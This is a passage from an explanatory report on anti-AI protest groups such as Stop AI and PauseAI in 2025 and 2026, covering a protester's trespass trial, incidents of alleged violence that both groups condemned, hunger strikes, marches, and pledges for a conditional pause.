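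Kaufmyn also had to connect the blockade to preventing the harm. A reasonable person could believe that AI might kill everyone and still doubt that locking a closed office on a Saturday was necessary to prevent it. Evidence from Altman or any other AI expert would have helped establish the danger but would hardly have helped show that the blockade was necessary.

Two appeal rulings from outside California's courts show why this connection matters. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters splashed fake blood in a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American aid to El Salvador. A federal appeals court called this indirect civil disobedience because the protesters broke laws they did not object to in order to change a policy made elsewhere. It ruled that necessity could never excuse such protests. In 2019, however, an appeals court in Washington State ruled that a trial judge should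 have let Ken Ward, a climate protester, argue necessity to a jury. Ward had closed a valve on an oil pipeline, which directly stopped the flow of oil he was protesting against.

Neither ruling bound the judge in San Francisco, but the blockade falls somewhere between the two cases. It targeted the company building the technology, so it was more direct than the protest in the tax office, but it stopped much less than Ward did. Kaufmyn's supporters call her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to The Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. The comparison is poor in legal terms, because Parks disobeyed the segregation rules she opposed, while Kaufmyn had no objection to trespass laws.

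### What the jury heard

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, but when the trial opened the judge had not yet ruled on whether to allow that defence. Kaufmyn guessed the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed it and less if not. Neither Gazetteer SF nor the District Attorney reported the judge's decision.

The jury seems to have heard at least part of the argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for the defence. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and has warned about its dangers for years. He had no special knowledge of who chained the door, so he presumably testified about the danger, which was relevant mainly to the necessity defence. Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the guilty verdicts "given the testimony we had" from him. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the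 world", 2026), an Israeli news report, states that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

This is not proof, because a judge can let an expert testify and then decide that the evidence is too weak for the jury to consider the defence. Jurors also do not explain their verdicts, so ynet may have inferred their reasoning from the result. The jury probably knew why Kaufmyn thought she was justified, but it is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert told them they could acquit her for that reason.

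Gazetteer SF does not report what Russell said. On 4 May 2026, five weeks before the verdict, he had testified about AI in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) describes. Russell told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and an increasing lead, according to SecurityWeek. Similar testimony would have helped Kaufmyn explain why she did not expect companies to stop by themselves, but it would not have shown that she had no lawful way to make them stop.

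### The verdict and the sentence

On 9 June 2026 the District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours:

| Section of the Penal Code | Offence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 602.1(a) | Obstructing people who are trying to carry on a business open to the public, and refusing to leave | Guilty, but the judge dismissed the count, according to Mishaan |
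| 602(k) | Entering land with the intention of interfering with a lawful business | Guilty |
| 407 | Gathering with others to do something unlawful | Guilty |
| 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a warning to disperse | Guilty |

The District Attorney's release does not mention the dismissal, which Gazetteer SF reported later based on Mishaan's account. Both versions can be true if Begert dismissed the count after the jury's verdict. In that case, the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four offences, and three convictions remain.

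Mishaan said the dismissal was "because of first amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of free speech. This is plausible, because section 602.1 exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activities, while the trespass count contains no such exemption. Under section 602.1, prosecutors also had to show that someone was obstructing people who were trying to do business, which is difficult at a closed office, whereas for trespass it was enough that Kaufmyn entered the property intending to interfere.

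Some of the wording in the District Attorney's release makes the protest sound more dangerous than the reported facts do. The release describes the last offence as refusing to disperse "at a riot", but the law also covers unlawful assemblies, and the evidence it gives is that people sat in front of a door. Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end", but the release omits that the offices were closed. Its headline suggests that Kaufmyn chained the doors, although KQED's reporter saw Reichstadter do it. These problems do not undermine the convictions for trespass or refusing to disperse, because Kaufmyn had joined the protest and would not move.

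Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had expected about 30 days. Her sentence was 14 days, but she would serve only seven because California prisoners earn extra credit for each day in jail. She also received fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that she began her term on Friday 14 August, almost 18 months after the blockade.

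The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. During the blockade, the police had offered the protesters a sidewalk a few feet from the door. The order bars her from that sidewalk, even for a lawful protest. Mishaan said she would challenge the order at the next court date.

Several news outlets called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Kaufmyn was probably the first to be sentenced to jail for it, but Reichstadter had already spent time in the same county's jail in December 2025 after protesting outside OpenAI. He was held for allegedly breaking a court order and had not yet been convicted.

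### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but that she would continue organising even in jail. She said Stop AI was beginning to turn its attention from AI executives to the politicians in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". In April the group was still concentrating on company headquarters. It had started demonstrating outside City Hall before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, so her sentence was not the only reason for the change.

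The first politician Kaufmyn hoped to persuade was Rafael Mandelman, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. She knew him from his time on the board of City College, and he had once attended her divorce party. The supervisors could pass a resolution against AGI or make life harder for AI companies there, but they cannot impose the national or international ban that Stop AI wants. A company could also move its offices out of the city.

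The new strategy would weaken a necessity defence in any future trial, because prosecutors could argue that it was a legal alternative protesters should have used. But the public may find it easier to support. Stop AI had struggled to draw attention to the trial in San Francisco. About 20 members came to the press conference on the first day, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Another 20 or so people came to hear about the sentence. Kaufmyn said the first-day turnout was low partly because the court had told her only the previous Thursday to appear.

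### The 2026 arrests in Washington and at Anthropic

Four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, police in Washington arrested 13 people at the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 student activists had occupied the lobby for two hours on 10 August. The police report lists the offence as unlawful entry. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, organised the protest with QuitGPT, a campaign against AI. It was one of many protests planned that month in more than 20 states to urge politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

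The students used Stop AI's tactics, but their reported demands included neither a pause nor a ban. One of their signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator", and an organiser, Raya Gupta, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and the influence of technology companies on elections. A government could respond to all of these complaints, for example by limiting political donations, and still let OpenAI train a more powerful model.

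Stop AI itself was involved on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when more than 100 people demonstrated outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. By 2:30 that afternoon, police had handcuffed four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors to the lobby (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). A police lieutenant told Pho that all four would get a ticket and a court date and then be free to go. So Reichstadter, at least, was still joining blockades after the turn towards City Hall.

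Some people in the crowd feared an investment bubble, while others worried that companies were doing their research with models they could not control, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). One demonstrator, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

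Some protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. This is narrower than Stop AI's permanent ban on AGI, because people at AI companies could still develop more powerful models. It also differs from PauseAI's proposal, which limits large training runs whether people or AI systems design them. A supporter of either group could back it as a first step. Reichstadter himself has called for an immediate ban on AI development. Reports did not name the other three people arrested, so their views on a pause or a permanent ban are unknown.

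Police also arrested at least four people in New York that day for trying to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a separate protest. One of the groups behind it, Stop Funding Billionaires, feared that pension funds would lose money on Anthropic's shares, and other protesters objected to the company's work for the military. Selling the shares on different terms would have met the first complaint without slowing AI development.

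## The November 2025 threat to OpenAI and the groups' rules on violence

Matthew Hall had led Stop AI for less than three weeks when a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November 2025 broke down over the wording of messages for a demonstration, according to Hall and Kaufmyn. They said Sam Kirchner walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. Hall said Kirchner came to him that evening to demand access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went to hospital with Hall, who later showed a reporter his discharge form. The form supports Hall's claim that he needed an examination, but not his account of who hit him. The reporter could not reach Kirchner for comment.

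Hall said that Kirchner was apologetic on Monday but also exasperated by the movement's slowness, and that he no longer believed in non-violence. Members of Stop AI called the San Francisco police, without result. The group expelled Kirchner and dealt with the matter privately for the next few days.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. He then missed the court hearing over the February blockade. Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked, with nobody inside. His laptop and phone were there, but his bicycle was gone. The members called the police again and warned AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous.

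OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes an internal alert about a Stop AI activist who had reportedly expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". A senior member of the security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat.

### What is established about Kirchner

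It is unclear whether Kirchner threatened anyone at OpenAI directly. Goldman reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". City Journal, a conservative American magazine, reports a call about a man making threats near one of the offices, but says nobody knew whether the man was Kirchner. Kirchner's colleagues made several emergency calls about him. The police report, OpenAI's alert and Stop AI's public statement may therefore all be based on accounts from the same few people, in which case they do not confirm one another.

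Stop AI described a fear that Kirchner might get a weapon, but others retold it as an attempt to buy one. In its statement, reposted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a member "who refused to give him access to funds", and that the victim came to fear he "might procure a weapon". City Journal reported that the member had refused to let Kirchner buy a weapon with the group's money, and Transformer that the member had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Hall himself said only that he had worried about what Kirchner might spend the money on.

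Kirchner's arrest warrant is for the missed hearing, not the alleged assault or threat. Some of his friends thought at first that he had gone camping. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing.

Stop AI warned the police within a day of the alleged assault but did not warn the companies until Friday. Its members thought the situation was under control while they were still in touch with him. That was a risky judgement about a man who, by their own account, had just hit a colleague and renounced non-violence. But Stop AI did report one of its founders to the police and to the companies it wanted to close, and then named him in public. An organisation that secretly tolerated violence would have had little reason to do this.

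### What each group forbids

PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law or use violence, and it counts property damage as violence. They may not chain themselves to doors, barricade gates, trespass or otherwise interfere with an AI company's work. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has described its protests as people standing in one place and perhaps making a speech, without blocking the street or keeping anyone from their job.

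Stop AI has pledged never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does, but it permits and even plans lawbreaking. Its members drew on *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, a 1973 book by the political scientist Gene Sharp that lists methods including sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". Stop AI's rules therefore allowed chaining OpenAI's doors, while PauseAI would have forbidden it even if nobody had been arrested.

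PauseAI's rule is easier to apply because a volunteer usually knows whether an act is legal. Stop AI has to judge when obstruction becomes intimidation, and must do so with members who joined because lawful protest seemed too slow. This does not mean blockades lead to violence. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter took part in the same blockade as Kirchner, and neither is accused of hurting anyone.

After the lockdown, PauseAI disavowed Kirchner. PauseAI US added that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", according to Transformer. PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, which is consistent with that statement if the protest took place before he founded Stop AI that year.

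PauseAI has since extended its idea of non-violence to speech, as it showed by objecting to attacks on people's character when it broke with PauseAI US. Readers of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* argued about, among other things, Holly Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees. One reader thought it came close to calling for state violence. Another replied that societies hold trials so that people do not settle such matters by force.

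The second reader is right about trials in general, but Nuremberg is an unfortunate model. The main tribunal there sentenced twelve men to death, partly for crimes that no statute had defined when they committed them. An AI researcher could reasonably take the comparison as a threat, even if Elmore meant only a fair trial.

One commenter suspected that a funder's restrictions had made PauseAI overcautious. The commenter wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances AI safety work, would not fund advocacy or anything resembling a call for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character calls for it. If the commenter is right, the rule on character may be meant more to reassure funders than to express a considered view of what violence is.

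### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

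The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that federal officials allege he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction". The document was called "Your Last Warning". It also listed names and addresses for several heads of AI companies and their investors, according to Local News Matters' *Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (2026).

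Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

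He had been in contact with both groups. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which many peaceful campaigners could also have written.

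PauseAI says he held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI volunteered this unflattering detail, which makes the rest of its account more believable. Elmore said the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

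Several months before the attack, Moreno-Gama introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he received "a firm 'yes'" and never posted there again.

Both groups condemned the attack and argued that peaceful campaigns make such attacks less likely. PauseAI wrote that the alternative to an organised movement is isolated, desperate people with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. But she thought non-violent organising was now even more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".

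Moreno-Gama is a difficult case for this argument because he had found both groups and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. The groups can reply that he never took part in their work, so he never had the company or the peaceful tasks they offer. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but it also meant that when he asked whether he could discuss violence, he left after one exchange, and nobody there had another chance to dissuade him or learn what he meant. A moderator might have learned more by answering "yes, and why do you ask?"

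### Whether certainty of doom invites violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. City Journal argues that belief in doom supplies a moral reason for violence. To someone who believes AI is about to kill everyone, hurting a few people to prevent it can look like the lesser evil, much as it might seem right to shoot a man who is about to blow up a city. One of Stop AI's defenders has claimed that AGI is over 99% likely to cause extinction, which fits this reasoning.

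Some people who fear AI see the same logic. A commenter on the LessWrong post about PauseAI US wrote that the natural response to "these people are going to kill you" is at least protest and "really has no upper bound". Listeners therefore doubt that campaigners who ask only for polite debate believe their own warnings.

The argument that violence is justified to prevent extinction depends on whether violence makes extinction less likely, and a high estimate of the danger does not answer that. With about 8 billion people alive, an attack that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which seems to justify almost anything. But an attack that raised the chance by the same amount would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can do the same calculation. Near-certainty adds a psychological effect by removing the doubt that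 stops many people from doing something terrible for a cause.

Violence would probably make a pause or a ban less likely. A company can replace a murdered executive, and its rivals would carry on. Both groups also need voters and politicians who are willing to be seen with them. Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns against governments, the source of Stop AI's 3.5% target, also supports peaceful methods. Violence would drive away potential allies inside the companies, too. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* notes that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry.

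People who expect disaster have also been mostly peaceful. PauseAI alone has hundreds of members, and reporters have connected two people with threats or attacks, one of whom never belonged to either group. Mauro Lubrano, the Bath lecturer, told Goldman it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He distinguishes campaigners who want regulation or a pause from extremists who want to destroy technology by force.

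This does not refute Weiss-Blatt, who claims only that a few vulnerable people may act. A belief can be harmless in nearly everyone who holds it and still help push one person in a hundred thousand towards murder. Two cases cannot show how often that happens, or whether these two men would have become violent over something else. Friends said Kirchner was under great strain and often talked about AI killing his sister, but he was also losing a struggle over his group's message. Moreno-Gama's lawyer blames psychosis, but if the prosecutors are right about the document, Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction at least helped determine whom he attacked.

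Violence is also hard to predict because it is rare. Suppose one believer in 10,000 is dangerous, and moderators could spot 90% of the dangerous ones while wrongly suspecting only 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 believers, they would flag nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. These rates are invented, and real moderators would probably be less accurate. One of Stop AI's advisers, who knew Kirchner personally, wrote afterwards that they felt responsible for not having seen that he might go so far.

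Campaigners can still choose their words carefully. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted ways with the podcast host John Sherman in 2025, soon after hiring him, when it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the danger. Saying that AI may cause extinction is quite different, and AI executives have said it too. If campaigners hid their sincere estimates of the risk, the public would be less informed, and frightened people could still hear the same estimates from the companies.

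Emile Torres, a prominent supporter of Stop AI and critic of effective altruism, warned in 2025 that people in the AI safety community might start talking about military strikes or targeted killings. Later that year, a founder of Stop AI came under suspicion, and Torres denounced his alleged actions. PauseAI accepts that governments might need military force to enforce a treaty in extreme cases, so its rule of non-violence applies to campaigners but not to states. A government acting under a treaty has to answer to courts, voters and other governments, whereas nobody can hold a lone attacker to account until after the attack.

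PauseAI's moral objection to violence does not depend on whether violence would work. After the April attack, the group wrote that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". The strategic case against violence is easier to support with evidence, but it restrains campaigners less reliably because it can fail when they lose patience. By Hall's account, Kirchner gave up on non-violence because he thought it was not working.

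## Hunger strikes and marches, 2023 to 2026

PauseAI campaigns for its treaty by lawful means, mainly demonstrations, letters and meetings with politicians. In 2025 and 2026 other campaigners also protested lawfully, some for demands closer to Stop AI's.

### How PauseAI expects protest to lead to a treaty

In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. They think many politicians are in her position. Politicians may accept that AI could kill everyone and still do nothing, because acting would mean fighting a growing industry and no voter has ever written to them about it. MIRI and ControlAI, a group that briefs politicians on extinction risk, already supply arguments and policy proposals, and PauseAI wants to add support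 from voters.

PauseAI takes its idea of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought a movement had to show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, a letter to a politician need not be well written, because it only has to show that one more constituent cares and may remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI gives supporters a tool called Activoice that sends a personalised email in under a minute. This increases the number of emails but makes each one weaker evidence of commitment, since politicians can guess how little time it took.

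PauseAI uses marches in the same way, to show how many people want a pause. To get more people to march, it trains organisers who then train others. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people hand out flyers and hold a first event, and then brings them into a monthly call with other local groups. Da Rui and Fournes cite a study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. The study found that all the applicants believed in the cause, and that those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly because they had friends who were going and experience of organising.

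PauseAI expects to help with three of the five conditions that da Rui and Fournes set for a pause: public pressure, political will in several countries, and a movement ready to act in a crisis. It leaves agreement among experts and the technical plan mostly to others. A government with enough standing would then have to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 summit.

Da Rui and Fournes also borrow a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs four kinds of people. Citizens make the concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, change agents organise the public, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. PauseAI considers itself a change agent and says the four roles need one another. By that reasoning PauseAI would benefit from rebels like Stop AI, even though it forbids its own volunteers to break the law and refuses to ally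 with anyone it expects to foster violence.

### From two protesters to a thousand

In 2023 PauseAI often protested where politicians and executives were meeting. Its list of protests includes one in Melbourne, where Sam Altman was speaking, and one outside Britain's Foreign Office that urged the UN Security Council to pause the largest training runs. PauseAI and its allies planned demonstrations at seven places in six countries on 21 October, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. On 1 November it protested at Bletchley Park during the British AI summit. In December 2025 PauseAI went to Amsterdam to ask the Dutch government and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, to stop supplying companies that were developing superintelligence. That request was closer to PauseAI's treaty plan, which relies on controlling the chip supply.

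The first big London march was on 28 February 2026. More than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to Google's and Meta's, according to PauseAI (2026). They demanded that the chief executives of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. PauseAI UK organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harm from existing AI products, and Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. Maxime Fournes told the crowd that people with very different worries had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports.

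That breadth makes the turnout harder to interpret. Joseph Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the two main groups brought equal numbers, and that PauseAI UK's protests had doubled in size about every seven months. A reader replied that only about 150 of the 300 had therefore come to demand a pause, and that the earlier figures did not clearly show exponential growth. Miller accepted most of this but thought 150 was too low, because many people had come for both causes. He called the seven-month figure rough and said the march was too big to count properly. Pull the Plug put the turnout at 500.

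Miller also said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been busy and had put less work into it. This supports PauseAI's view that organisers matter. It fits less well with Miller's claim that progress in AI will be the main cause of PauseAI's growth, because AI did not become less capable that month.

AI news brought in supporters in September 2026. On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" at over 10%. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's alignment methods work. The following week, PauseAI supporters demonstrated outside the British prime minister's office in Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction': AI Protesters Take Scientists' Warning to Downing Street* (2026) dates the protest to Wednesday 16 September,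 while Foot dates it to 15 September. Miller told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause.

Two months later, on 21 November, around 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally for a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. The figure comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small news site, which does not name the city. If it is right, PauseAI was growing faster than Miller's trend of doubling every seven months, which would have turned 300 people in February into about 720 by then.

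The rally also gives a rough idea of how many people who sign up will turn out. If the tens of thousands who joined the British campaign in September numbered at least 20,000, and if the rally was in Britain, no more than one in 20 of them came. That is a decent rate for a group that had about 100 reliable volunteers in Britain a few months earlier. Miller imagines a march of a million people as one way to win. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at his rate, though he expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner.

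### What PauseAI can show from lawmakers

PauseAI's best-documented results are in Britain. In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing fits PauseAI's hope that public criticism changes what companies do, but the company may have had other reasons.

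PauseAI UK proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in Parliament in December 2025, and sent every MP a memo beforehand. Miller believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, then tabled PauseAI's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill. Miller describes one such proposal, a modest measure, as a way to tell the institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. When PauseAI UK screened a documentary in Parliament about California's failed AI bill, SB 1047, the audience included only two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

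Eight members of the European Parliament attended the Brussels conference. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, spoke about extending the code of practice for general-purpose models. According to da Rui and Fournes, he suggested conditional limits on developing models beyond certain levels of ability, which would be a step towards a pause. In Miller's milder account, Benifei argued that the code could cover how companies use their models internally. Neither account mentions a formal proposal.

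PauseAI's German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, and persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. In the United States, where a pause would matter most, PauseAI US planned its first national lobbying conference, PauseCon US, for April 2026. It invited volunteers to learn how to lobby and then meet their representatives' staff in Washington. A PauseAI US staff member later said the group's top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

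None of these meetings, letters and speeches has produced a law pausing any AI development. PauseAI expects to build support for years before a crisis lets it win, so the lack of a law does not prove its method wrong. But this also makes its theory hard to test, because successful preparation and failure would look much the same until the crisis comes.

### Doubts about a mass movement

Some critics within the AI safety community think PauseAI's protests make the field look less serious. They dislike chants that call company leaders reckless, and one compared the group to an amateur who joins a professional football team and makes the other players worse. Others fear that alliances with artists, environmentalists and critics of current AI products will lead to rules about image generators and data centres that would do little to prevent extinction.

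There is some evidence of this risk within PauseAI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the branch's new members care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The branch still puts extinction first when it talks to politicians. Miller thinks the group's name also helps, because it is hard for new members to turn a group called PauseAI into a campaign about copyright.

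A reader of da Rui and Fournes passed on another worry from a private group chat, that companies will capture whatever political energy the movement creates. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate American railways and which the railways came to influence. Public anger about AI might likewise lead to rules that protect the biggest companies from competitors. One reply was that this could happen to any regulation, so it is no reason to avoid a popular movement in particular. The first reader responded that private diplomacy might be harder to take over than a public campaign. Matilda da Rui answered that a clear demand makes tampering easy to notice, and that politicians and companies will find it easier to exploit public anger if nobody organises it.

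A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* tried to put a number on success by multiplying three guesses:

- a 50% chance that protests keep growing at the same rate
- a 10% chance of an AI accident big enough to fill the streets
- a 10% chance that the government then acts

The result is 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two probabilities are connected, because an accident that frightened millions would also frighten the government. He put the chance of such an accident at 30% and called the chance of a response after it "fairly high". If that means 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which is 15 times the reader's figure. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, and even 7.5% is only the chance that the British government promises to open negotiations, not the chance of a treaty.

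Da Rui and Fournes replied to such doubts in mid-2026 by arguing that a social movement was still missing. Experts had already explained the danger and policy groups had written proposals, they said, but politicians had not acted, so more warnings and proposals would probably not be enough. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its money was due to run out in October 2026. It wanted $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes was over 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years.

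The argument identifies a real gap but does not show that a movement would fill it. As da Rui and Fournes admit, countries restricted human cloning without a mass movement. They answer that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to build AI than they had to clone people. That is true, and it is reason to expect both that a treaty will need more public pressure and that any given amount of pressure will achieve less.

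### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in September 2025, shortly after he and Stop AI parted. He wanted the company to quit the race to build more powerful AI and work to end that race. On the ninth day he told Futurism that no AI company had a right to endanger his life and his family's, and that the right thing was to "stop the global race toward really dangerous AI". He fasted for 30 days, and Anthropic continued to develop its Claude models.

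In the same month, Michaël Trazzi, who had made the documentary about SB 1047, and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They made a much smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his fast after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet ended his after 16 days.

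A hunger strike suits either demand. It harms nobody except the striker and usually breaks no law, so a person who rejects blockades can still use it. It also shows commitment more convincingly than an email. The strikers differed in how much they demanded. Anthropic could have satisfied Reichstadter only by abandoning its main business, while Hassabis could have satisfied Trazzi and Sheremet with a one-sentence statement that would require nothing of his company unless all its rivals also stopped.

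Hassabis came close to saying that sentence four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that he had always dreamed of companies collaborating scientifically as AGI came near.

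It is hard to know how much the strikers influenced this. Chang's question was almost the same as their demand, so their campaign may have helped put it on the agenda, but Hassabis said he was already on record with his hopes. Trazzi and Sheremet had also wanted a promise about what his company would do, whereas "I think so" was only an opinion about what he would advocate. PauseAI still cited his support at the London march in February and called on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to match it.

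By July Hassabis wanted a more formal arrangement, in which the United States would create a standards body to receive new models 30 days before their launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the models turned out to pose major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. Trazzi and Sheremet had instead wanted a pause as soon as the other companies agreed to one, whether or not tests had found anything wrong.

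### Stop the AI Race and the conditional pause

Trazzi next organised a campaign called Stop the AI Race. In March 2026, nearly 200 people demonstrated outside Anthropic in San Francisco, then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. He said the marchers feared that recursive self-improvement could lead to human extinction.

The marchers asked each chief executive to promise publicly to pause development if the others did. Futurism introduced the march as a call for "a complete stop to AI development", but an executive who made this promise could keep training new models until the others stopped.

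Reichstadter also marched, as did members of PauseAI, according to Futurism. Stop AI was there too, so supporters of both groups marched for a demand that neither had written. The demand was for a promise to stop and did not specify when work could resume, so PauseAI and Stop AI did not have to agree on how long a halt should last.

The campaign marched again in July. By then the promise was to depend on every other major laboratory in the world credibly pausing too. The condition is strict because it includes Chinese companies and implies that somebody could check the pauses. One company's refusal would release all the others. If seven major laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven would agree would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

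Whether the companies would keep such a promise depends on what they want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. The table shows how a company might rank the four outcomes, from 3 for the best to 0 for the worst. The middle column gives the rankings in a prisoner's dilemma, and the last column gives those of a company that thinks winning the race would not be worth the danger.

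| What happens | Company that wants to win | Company that fears winning |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rivals pause | 3 | 2 |
| Everyone pauses | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone races | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while its rivals race | 0 | 0 |

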